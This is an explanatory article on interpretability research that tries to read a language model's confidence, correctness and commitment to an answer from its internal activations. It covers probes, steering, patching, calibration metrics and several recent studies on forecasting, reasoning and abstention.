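# Reading how firmly a language model is committed from its activations

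## Commitment, confidence and how activations are read

A language model is a program that continues text. It works out each continuation in stages, and each stage produces long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can record and analyse. Activations carry information about what the model will answer, how likely that answer is to be right and what the model is about to do. Whether they also show how firmly the model holds an answer, belief, value or plan is a separate question. It matters for oversight because people who monitor only a model's text don't learn of a decision until the model writes it down or acts on it.

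"Firmly" can mean several things here. In a hypothetical example, two models are asked when a certain bridge opened, and both answer 1932. Model A gives this answer a probability of 90%, and model B gives it 60%. A user then objects to the answer in ten separate conversations, wording the objection differently each time. Model A drops its answer in six of the ten and model B in one. Model A is more committed as measured by probability, but model B is more committed as measured by how often it keeps its answer when challenged.

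Both models are right only if the bridge opened in 1932. Measuring correctness means comparing their answer with a trusted answer key, which doesn't involve either model's internal state.

Confidence is the model's internal estimate of the probability that its answer is right, which is 90% for A and 60% for B. Researchers estimate it from the probability the model assigns to the words of the answer, from the share of repeated runs that end in the same answer, or from the activations. The model's stated confidence, which is the figure it gives when asked, can differ from this internal estimate. Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that turn out to be right. Measuring it takes many answers, because a single answer can't show whether 90% was a good estimate.

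An answer is settled once further reasoning by the model no longer changes it. Neither the probabilities nor the ten objections measure this. To measure it, researchers can cut off the reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) at each point and make the model answer at once, a method called forced answering. Suppose A would answer 1932 from its tenth token onwards, while B would switch between 1932 and 1934 until its four-hundredth. A's answer then settles earlier than B's, although B is the one that keeps its answer when the user objects. The definition covers only the model's own reasoning, so a model can still abandon a settled answer the first time a user objects.

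Resistance to change, or commitment strength, is the amount of further reasoning, evidence or pressure needed to change a model's answer. The ten objections give a crude measure: A keeps its answer in 40% of the conversations and B in 90%. A better test would use challenges of increasing strength, from a mild "are you sure?" to a dated photograph of the opening ceremony, and record which one changes each model's answer. High resistance is not always good, since B would be wrong to keep its answer if the bridge opened in 1934 and the user produced the photograph.

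In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) make one of these distinctions for models that search for evidence and use tools over many steps. They separate whether a process has stabilised from whether its result is correct. They also distinguish what they measure, the similarity of a model's activations across repeated runs of the same task, from what they hope it tracks, which they call "representational commitment". Similarly, a reading from activations should be called commitment strength only after someone has compared it with real attempts to change the model's answer.

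### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a part known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their output to what was already there. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector h for a token after layer ℓ is

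h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention output + MLP output.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, calls this running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added. The study describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate. What one layer adds stays available to later ones unless some layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

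In most of the research on commitment, "the activations" are residual-stream vectors at a chosen layer and token. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examines Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Each token has 29 vectors, counting the starting vector. The choice of token determines how much the model has written when the vector is read. Kazei reads at the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced a word. A vector read two hundred tokens into a reasoning trace can reflect anything the model has written so far.

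Single numbers in these vectors rarely mean anything on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are lines in activation space along which a property such as confidence appears to vary. A vector's position along a direction is a single number called its projection. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support for the view that some concepts correspond to directions, and substantial evidence against the view that all of them do. A method that looks for a single line could miss commitment strength if the model represents it in a curved or scattered way.

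### Probes and directions

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations and leaves the model unchanged. The linear probe, the commonest kind, has a weight for each number in the activation vector h and a constant b:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight in w, adds up the results and b, and applies the sigmoid to turn the total into a value p between 0 and 1. For example, if h = (1.5, 1), w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the total is 1.5 and p is about 0.82. To build a probe, a researcher records activations for many examples, labels each example, and fits w and b so that p is high for one label and low for the other. The researcher then judges the probe by its accuracy on examples left out of the fitting.

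What a probe measures depends on the labels used to train it. Suppose a researcher records model A's activations at the end of a thousand answers. The researcher can train a probe for correctness by labelling each answer right or wrong, or a probe for resistance to change by labelling the same answers according to whether the model kept or dropped them when challenged. The two probes may point in similar or quite different directions, so the researcher has to compare them to find out.

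Linear probes in this form go back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which fitted them to image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a system. In ResNet-50, one of these networks, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block measured. Deeper layers cannot add information about the image, since each layer computes only from the one before it, but they rearrange the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A probe's accuracy therefore measures how accessible a property is at some point in the network, not how much information the network holds there.

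A probe can be applied to any layer, so researchers often try them all. Using the test data to choose the best of 29 layers, then reporting that layer's score, will overstate the result. Kazei notes that the best layer will tend to score slightly above a baseline even when the activations carry no signal. The remedy, described in *Why2Speak* (2026), is to choose the layer using only the training data.

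A reasoning trace may run to thousands of tokens, and a probe that is to score the whole trace has to combine their vectors first. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, set out the usual methods. Mean pooling takes the plain average of the vectors h₁ to h_N. Attention pooling takes a weighted average Σ aᵢhᵢ, with weights

aᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ),

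where q is a further vector that the researcher fits along with the probe. Tokens whose activations align with q then count for more, which helps if the signal sits in a few places and a plain average would dilute it. Pooling has a cost for anyone who wants a warning, because a score pooled over the complete trace arrives only when the trace is complete. A probe meant to give lead time has to pool over the tokens written so far.

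A direction can also come from simple averages. If μ₊ is the mean activation over examples that have a property and μ₋ the mean over examples that lack it, the difference-of-means direction is

v = μ₊ − μ₋.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared this direction with the weights of a fitted probe, using simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in. They argue for the difference of means because fitting a probe for accuracy can move w away from the direction along which truth varies. This happens when an unrelated feature varies along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction, because tilting w cancels the feature's interference and helps to sort the examples. In their experiments the two methods classified about equally well, but intervening along the difference-of-means directions had more effect on the model's output. However,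 v picks up everything that differs between the two sets of examples. If the answers a model keeps under challenge are also shorter, length becomes part of the "commitment" direction.

### Changing the activations

Probes and projections only observe. To find out whether a direction affects what a model does, researchers change the activations while it runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction at a chosen layer,

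h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. The vector v can be a difference of means or the weights of a probe. If a push along a supposed confidence direction made a model hedge more or less often, in proportion to α, that would be evidence that the direction influences hedging, and researchers have run causal tests of this kind on confidence. Barez and colleagues add two cautions. A direction found on one kind of text may fail on another, and a push may alter several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use.

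Patching overwrites some of a model's activations during one run with activations stored from the same model's run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with three passes through a model. The first pass runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and the researcher stores the activations. The second runs on "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the stored one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts, and if nothing changes, the information was somewhere else. A full experiment repeats the third pass across layers, tokens and pairs of prompts.

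Marks and Tegmark used patching to decide where to look for truth. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two solved examples and then the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, to be marked true or false. They copied activations into this run, one position at a time, from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The model's answer shifted with three groups of activations, which lay over the city's name, over the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the very end of the prompt, just before the answer. Marks and Tegmark went on to study directions for truth in the second group. One could look for commitment in the same way, by copying activations from a conversation in which model A kept its answer into one in which it abandoned it.

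### Scoring a reading

A probe, or the model itself, can assign each of many answers a probability of being right. Sarfati and colleagues distinguish two merits that such scores can have. Discrimination means that right answers score higher than wrong ones, and calibration means that answers scored at 0.7 are right about 70% of the time.

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The positive cases need not be right answers. They can equally be answers the model later drops or actions it later takes. For calibration the usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by their score, takes the gap in each bin between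 the mean score and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − mean score in bin b|.

The Brier score uses no bins. It is the average squared difference between each score pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one: (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)². Lower values are better, and a confident error raises the Brier score far more than a hesitant one.

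In an example with twenty answers, ten have a score of 0.9, and six of those are right; the other ten have a score of 0.5, and five of those are right. The gap between accuracy and score is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. The answers at 0.9 add 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.3 to the total squared error and those at 0.5 add 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so the Brier score is 5.8 / 20 = 0.29. For AUROC, the eleven right and nine wrong answers make 99 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 30 of them, lower in 20 and the same in 49. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 54.5 / 99, or about 0.55.

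| Scores for the two groups of ten | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.290 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 for all twenty | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |

Lowering the 0.9 scores to 0.6 makes the scores perfectly calibrated but does not change AUROC, which depends only on their order. The scores would also be perfectly calibrated if every answer received 0.55, the overall success rate, but they would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Expected calibration error can also miss poor calibration, because opposite errors can cancel within a wide bin. If eight of the ten answers at 0.5 had been right and all twenty answers had shared one bin, the mean score and the share of right answers would both have been 0.7, giving an error of zero.

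### Decodable and used

Even a probe with an AUROC close to 1 shows only that a property is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations. The model may not use it. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that this can happen because researchers train the probe after the model and separately from it, for a task the model was not performing. Ravichander and colleagues, whose work Belinkov reviews, trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property did not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read it from the models' activations.

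One way to test for use is to remove the property and watch the behaviour. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, deletes the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction,

h̃ = h − ((h·w) / ‖w‖²) w,

fits a new probe to what remains, deletes again, and then checks whether the model does its original task any worse. Belinkov reports that properties which probes read well did not always cost the model much when Elazar and colleagues took them out. Earlier work by Giulianelli and colleagues had pointed the other way: adjusting activations with the help of a probe for singular and plural improved a model's verb agreement. So some decodable properties are in use and some are not, and the probe's accuracy does not tell them apart. The removal test is itself imperfect. As Barez and colleagues note, unchanged behaviour may mean that the model holds a second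 copy of the information, and a drop in performance may come from damage to neighbouring properties.

The gap matters for commitment. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a model weighing several candidates writes their names, and that just before it writes a name, its activations must contain what it needs to produce that name. A probe could therefore read "1932" from model B without B having committed to an answer. Decodability may be enough for a probe used only as an alarm, which has to flag trouble but need not explain it, and Barez and colleagues accept that use. Claiming that a model has committed to an answer requires stronger evidence.

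A more basic doubt is whether the probe is reading the model at all. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observed that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn a task by itself, and they used a control task to check for this. The real task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary received a random label that it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control; a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity, 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The hidden layer raised accuracy by only 0.1 points and made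 the score much weaker evidence about ELMo. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, so the choice of measure can also change how layers rank.

Controls that assign random labels to words suit properties of words, but Belinkov remarked that it was unclear how to extend the idea to whole sentences. Work on reasoning traces adapts the control to the shortcuts a probe could use there. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the label depends partly on a state's position in the trace, so a probe might do well just by working out the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by working out the position. Another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. Selectivity is then the real probe's AUROC minus the control probe's.

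Text-only baselines guard against a different mistake, which is to think a probe detects the model's view of a question when it only detects features of the question itself. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the standard baseline, which trains the same kind of classifier as the probe on each prompt's word counts, weighted so that rare words count more than words found in most prompts (TF-IDF). Kazei gives an example of what such a baseline catches. If the easy questions in a test concern older events and the hard ones concern events after the model's training data ends, a probe for correctness may have learned little more than whether a question mentions 2025. Kazei therefore compares each probe with the best of four baselines, which use the question's words, simple features such as its length, its subject area, and its expected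 difficulty, and credits the activations only with the probe's margin over that baseline. If a probe reaches 85% and the best baseline 82%, the activations have contributed three points, which may be within the noise.

Beating a word-count classifier shows only that the activations provide information that word counts don't capture. A model computes its activations from the text, so a powerful enough reader, such as a second copy of the model, could in principle recover everything in them from the text.

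Tests of a probe for commitment strength need to rule out confidence as a shortcut, as well as the text. If models tend to drop the answers they are unsure of, a probe that predicts which answers a model will drop when challenged may only be measuring confidence. The baselines should therefore include the model's confidence along with the words of the question. A probe that measures only confidence would fail on a pair like models A and B, where the more confident model is the less resistant to challenge.

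## Predicting whether an answer will be right

A correctness probe estimates how likely it is that a model's answer will turn out right, usually from activations recorded before the model has given the answer. Write x for the question, rₜ for the first t tokens the model has written, and z for the outcome, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The target is then

P(z = 1 | x, rₜ).

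At t = 0 the model has read the question and written nothing. Models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so one question can lead to several answers. The target at t = 0 is therefore the share of runs that end in a right answer. All runs on a question have the same activations at this point, so a probe can distinguish easy questions from hard ones but can't predict which runs will succeed. It can do that only after the model has written something and the runs have diverged.

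The target leaves out which answer the model will give and how much evidence would change that answer. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a correctness probe carries any information about commitment.

### How researchers train a correctness probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a simple version of the recipe. They took open-ended questions with short answers, mostly from a large trivia collection called TriviaQA, and ran six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on them. For each question they stored the residual-stream vector at the last token of the question. The model then answered at temperature 0, a setting at which it always picks the most probable token, and they marked the answer right or wrong against the answer key. With w as the difference-of-means direction between right and wrong answers, a new question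 gets the score

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the two means. They chose the layer on 10,000 TriviaQA questions that they used for nothing else, then measured AUROC on unseen trivia questions and on five other sets of questions. The method needs little data. A direction from 160 labelled questions already worked well, and one from 2,560 matched one from the full 48,540.

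Most of the possible mistakes are in labelling the answers and splitting the data into training and test sets. Exact word matching would mark "the FBI" wrong where the answer key has "Federal Bureau of Investigation", so Sarfati and colleagues had another language model judge whether two answers meant the same. Length limits can cause labelling errors that are harder to notice. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found that only 60.6% of a model's answers to a set of school maths problems counted as correct when generation stopped after 224 tokens. With twice the limit, 94.2% of the answers that a program could read were correct. A probe trained on the first set of labels would largely have learned to predict long solutions. Researchers who sample several answers per question also have to keep each question's answers together, in either the training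 data or the test data. Otherwise the probe can do well by recognising questions it has already seen.

### Early results and the trouble with mathematics

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which pushed the estimate towards two thirds. The estimate came from a small output added to the model, taken at the last token of the question. Unlike training a probe, this method retrained the whole model along with the added output, so it shows what a model can learn to predict about itself rather than what its activations already made accessible.

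Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on unseen trivia questions. For an obscure question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the estimate rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article containing the answer preceded the question. After training on trivia alone, AUROC was 0.928 on simple arithmetic but 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths word problems. Adding arithmetic, code and story completion to the training raised the GSM8K figure to 0.752.

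The 2025 probes left the models unchanged and had the same problem. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.83 on unseen trivia questions. A classifier given only the text of the question did better on five of the six models, which suggests that much of the probes' signal there came from the question's subject and wording. The probes did better than the text classifiers on new kinds of question. When predicting whether a model would correctly name the country a city is in, the trivia-trained probes scored 0.73 to 0.88 and the text classifiers 0.66 to 0.71, so the activations did contain some information about the model's knowledge that carried over. The probes' scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.60 on GSM8K.

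The same probes scored 0.78 to 0.86 on single sums such as 5 plus 2, so their weakness on word problems does not extend to all mathematics. One plausible reason is that success on a word problem depends on steps the model has not yet taken when the question ends. A later experiment by Sarfati and colleagues fits this explanation. They read Qwen3-8B's activations after it had written out its working for a maths problem, just before it gave its final answer. On competition problems that the probe had not trained on, it reached an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for a score based on the probabilities of the tokens the model had written.

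### Forecasts of future events

Most of the study by Sarfati and colleagues, from the companies Goodfire and Eternis, concerns forecasting. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that Eternis trained further by reinforcement learning to predict events. The questions came from the OpenForesight dataset. A typical one asks where a court hearing will take place, and the prompt usually includes a few retrieved news articles. The model reasons, gives a short answer and states a probability that it is right. Sarfati and colleagues trained the probes on one forecast for each of about 52,000 questions and tested them on ten forecasts for each of 302 other questions.

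Besides mean pooling and attention pooling, they tried a third way of combining the vectors of many tokens. Covariance pooling starts from the matrix X, which has one row per token, and computes

C = (1/N) (XL)ᵀ(XR),

where L and R are fitted matrices that reduce each token's vector to 64 numbers. Each entry of C is the average, over tokens, of one of these numbers multiplied by another, so it is large when two features tend to be active at the same tokens. An average can't register this. If two features are each active on half the tokens, their averages are the same whether they occur together or never do.

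Probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun reasoning, reached an AUROC of about 0.76. The team's final probe, a covariance probe at layer 21 that reads late in the trace, also scored about 0.76, as did the model's stated confidence. But the probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 against 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% came true 70% of the time, and those at 75% only 44% of the time. The probes were also better calibrated on two general-purpose models, with errors of 0.054 on GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.102 on GLM-4.5-Air, against 0.287 and 0.255 for stated confidence. On both models, the probe also ranked forecasts better, but once the team removed traces that had already revealed the answer or a probability, this advantage remained clear only for GLM-4.5-Air.

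I think the calibration gap partly reflects how the probe was trained, and not only self-knowledge that the model fails to report. Training on thousands of outcomes teaches a probe how often this model is right, and the stated confidence had no such correction. In a maths experiment on a model trained to report calibrated confidence, the team did correct stated confidence using known outcomes. The corrected confidence had an error of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe. A probe could also score well on the forecasting prompts by detecting whether the articles mentioned the answer, because the model was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't.

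In the next experiment, the team deleted one article at a time from 354 questions, which gave 1,303 pairs of original and altered prompts, and measured how far the model's stated probability moved. It moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 pairs, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning trace changed no more than it would between two runs on the same prompt. In a companion test on 489 questions, the team inserted a fabricated article instead, and the model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it in 81% of cases. Across both tests, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability 84% of the time. It did so 78.5% of the time for the 107 deletions that changed the reasoning no more than a rerun would.

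Activations can therefore reflect the influence of evidence that the written reasoning omits. But the 84% is the agreement between two readings of the same altered run. The probe read the model after the article was removed, so the result does not show that anyone could have predicted from the original run which forecasts would change. That prediction would be much closer to a measure of commitment strength.

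To find out how much of a forecast exists before the reasoning, the team used forced answering on the 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster, with the reasoning trace left empty. The forced answer matched the most common answer after full reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two less familiar sets. Stated confidence was almost the same with and without reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90 across the test questions), and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. These forecasts were therefore largely fixed before reasoning began, although on a third of the test questions the immediate answer differed from the one that reasoning usually produced. This evidence comes from the model's answers and output probabilities. The probe with an AUROC of 0.76 read the smaller model's activations and predicted success, and nobody tested whether it could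 distinguish fixed forecasts from those that reasoning could still change.

### Confidence before and after solving

Forecasts that barely change during reasoning on some tasks may change more on others. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) tested models on nine datasets of factual, logical and mathematical questions. Each model estimated its chance of success, solved the problem, and then estimated the chance that its answer was right. The later estimate was better in nearly every setting. The largest gain was on mathematics with two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose stated confidence rose from an AUROC of 0.61 before solving to 0.77 afterwards.

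For five open models Kale also trained probes at both points, and then tried to get the benefit of the later probe without waiting for the answer. The later probe gives each training example a probability t of being right. A second predictor reads only the activations from before solving, and training minimises the squared gap between its output ĉ and that probability:

Σ (ĉᵢ − tᵢ)².

| AUROC, mean of five open models | Probe before solving | Distilled predictor | Probe after solving |
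|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The distilled predictor has the same input as the early probe, so it has no information about how the solution went. Its advantage must come from its training target, a probability, which separates lucky guesses from secure answers that a right-or-wrong label would treat alike. Kale also found that distilled predictors beat early probes when both had only 25 training examples, but that comparison favors distillation because the later probe that supplied the probabilities had learned from the full training set. The predictors worked on other datasets for the same kind of task but did much worse across kinds, for instance from factual recall to mathematics.

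### Question difficulty

A correctness probe may predict many wrong answers just by detecting which problems are hard. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reported that a probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 from the first four tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on 1,500 competition maths problems. Half of the problems were easy and half were hard, and the model solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. Those rates imply that a score based only on whether a problem was labelled easy or hard would reach an AUROC of 0.77 on this mixture. The probe scored 0.77 within the easy problems and 0.72 within the hard ones. Both are well above chance, but difficulty also varies within each half, so the probe may still be detecting difficulty there.

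Kadavath and colleagues had already tested whether P(IK) reflects a particular model's knowledge or only how hard the questions are in general. They took two models of equal size that had been trained on different text and looked at trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. The estimates therefore reflected each model's own knowledge as well as the general difficulty of the questions, though the gap was only about six percentage points.

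Kirin's study tests the objection more directly. It uses a looped model, Ouro-RLTT, which passes every token through the same 48 layers four times before predicting the next. Probes that rank finished answers improve mostly on the second pass, when the share of their top choices that are correct rises from 40% to 56% at an early layer (chance is 28%). The task is a set of logic puzzles with the answers True, False and Unknown. In an earlier version of the experiment, the probe read everything up to the line with the final answer. Kirin then found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by that line, so a probe could succeed by checking an answer the model had already given.

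The new version stops after 48 tokens and keeps only runs that have stated no answer by then. On 412 such runs, 45 of which ended wrong, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, while the probabilities of the tokens written so far gave 0.515. Prompt length and the number of proof steps did almost as well as the probe, at 0.686, without any access to the model. DeBERTa, a separate language model that Kirin trained to predict success from the same visible text, scored 0.770, but the test could not detect a difference that small between it and the probe. DeBERTa's score dropped to 0.523 when runs were labeled by their first answer instead of their last.

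For a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, the baseline included difficulty from the start. This baseline, which used token probabilities and facts about the question, scored 0.681. The activations alone scored 0.683, and everything together scored 0.734. The 95% interval for the gain of 0.053 over the baseline is −0.006 to 0.109, so across questions the activations may add little or nothing to what difficulty already predicts.

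Comparing two runs on the same question controls for difficulty. Among 73 pairs with one right and one wrong run, the probe gave the right run the higher score 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. The activations therefore contain information early on that separates good runs from bad ones. That information is also in the text, since a simple word-count classifier got 75% of the same pairs right. On GSM8K and on a second version of the model, the probe got 53% and 57%, which could be chance.

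In the same kind of comparison on finished computer programs, the probe had no consistent advantage over confidence read from the output. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, ranked passing and failing attempts at the same programming problem. For DiffuCoder, a model that writes code by repeatedly revising a partly blank text, the probe scored 0.842 and a measure of the model's own token-level uncertainty scored 0.838. For the conventional model Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe scored 0.677 and the probability of the completed code scored 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison covers only 19 problems, and the team picked the best layer using the test scores, which favours the probe.

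### From "probably right" to "firmly held"

A high correctness score doesn't show that the model has committed to an answer. Kadavath and colleagues relay an example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked for any composite number between 1 and 100. A number picked at random from that range is composite about three times in four, so an accurate correctness probe should give a score of about 75%, even though the model may not be committed to any particular number.

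A model can also be firmly committed to a wrong answer. Sarfati and colleagues sorted forecasting questions by how widely the 32-billion-parameter model's probability was spread over candidate answers before it reasoned. In the third of questions with the least spread, reasoning raised accuracy only from 54% to 56%. The model had effectively chosen its answers before reasoning, and almost half of them were wrong. Across all the questions where the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% and ended on the same wrong answer in 72%. An ideal correctness probe would give many of these forecasts a low score, but it would be a mistake to infer that the model was undecided. Mehta and Datta similarly distinguish a stable process from a correct result in agents.

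Probes also make mistakes. When Mistral 7B gave the writer A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, its activations got one of the highest correctness scores of any wrong answer in that test. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues observe that high-scoring errors are often near misses and that "I don't know" replies get low scores, so the direction probably tracks confidence as well as correctness.

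Kirin's logic puzzles show the clearest difference between correctness and commitment. Besides the correctness probe, Kirin trained a probe on the same first 48 tokens to predict which option a run would choose. On 155 runs that ended wrong, this second probe predicted the correct option 70% of the time and the option the run later chose 17% of the time. For pairs of runs on one question that ended in different options, it matched each run to its own option 54% of the time, which is no better than chance given the sample size. So the activations carried information about success but gave no sign of which answer a particular run would choose. Early decisions were also associated with wrong answers. In 78% of the pairs with one right and one wrong run, the wrong run stated its answer first, and the probe's success was concentrated in those pairs.

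An estimate of whether an answer is correct may not show whether more reasoning would change it. To save computation, Sarfati and colleagues built a rule that skips reasoning when it is unlikely to change the forecast. Basing the rule on the spread of candidate answers cut generated tokens by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy. Basing it on stated confidence helped little. They suggest that stated confidence follows the difficulty of the question rather than whether reasoning would change the answer.

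Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, used a correctness probe to decide when to intervene in a model's reasoning. They paused the model partway through a maths problem, had it write a question about its own reasoning, and used a probe on the activations before and after that question to predict the share of continuations that would end in the right answer. The predictions were reasonably calibrated. When the score was low, a second copy of the model answered the question and the first copy rewrote its last step. The probe identified solutions that were likely to fail, but not which of them the intervention would improve. Interventions made right solutions wrong as often as they made wrong ones right, and their success depended largely on how consistent the model's answers had been across repeated runs.

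Within-question comparisons rule out difficulty as an explanation, but they still compare right answers with wrong ones. A probe for resistance to change would need a similar control: it would have to be trained on runs that all gave the same answer to the same question. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) takes a step toward this by training one probe to predict whether the model will change its answer and another to predict whether the second answer is right. The baseline for these probes includes whether the first answer was correct, the probability of its tokens and the model's stated confidence. A further analysis adds the share of 20 sampled answers to the question that were right, so that general knowledge of the question isn't mistaken for a sign that this particular answer is about to change.

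## The confidence that a model acts on and reports

A probe can test whether a confidence signal is readable from a model's activations, but researchers have to look at the model's behaviour to find out whether it uses such a signal. They have studied whether the model gives or withholds an answer, and how much confidence it states when asked.

### Answering or abstaining

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues examined abstention in four phases. They turned SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, into multiple-choice questions with four options. They used 1,000 questions for the experiments and another 1,000 to calibrate the confidence scores. The main model was GPT-4o, but they also tested Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B in every phase except steering.

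In Phase 1 the model had to pick one of the four options. Its confidence was the probability it gave to the option it picked, after a correction called temperature scaling. This divides the logits z (the raw scores behind the token probabilities) by a constant τ:

Cᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

For GPT-4o the best τ was 4.1, which makes the probabilities much less extreme. The corrected scores had an expected calibration error of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90. In a separate pass, the model saw its own answer and rated it on a ten-class scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model could not yet abstain, so neither measure could reflect a decision to do so.

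Phase 2 added a fifth option, for not answering. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the others right, compared with 63.7% of all questions in Phase 1. Kumaran and colleagues then modelled its choices as

P(abstain) = sigmoid(β₀ + β_C·C + β_D·D),

where C is the Phase 1 confidence and D is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the sum in brackets is zero, so its implicit threshold is

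C = −(β₀ + β_D·D) / β_C.

For questions of average difficulty, the model shifted gradually from abstaining to answering at around 77% confidence. Confidence predicted abstention with a standardised effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia.

However, the 77% depends on which predictors the regression includes. With confidence as the only predictor, the published coefficients put the even point at 2.746 / 4.871, or about 56%. That version also leaves much of the behaviour unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of only 0.106, where 0 means no improvement over a constant guess.

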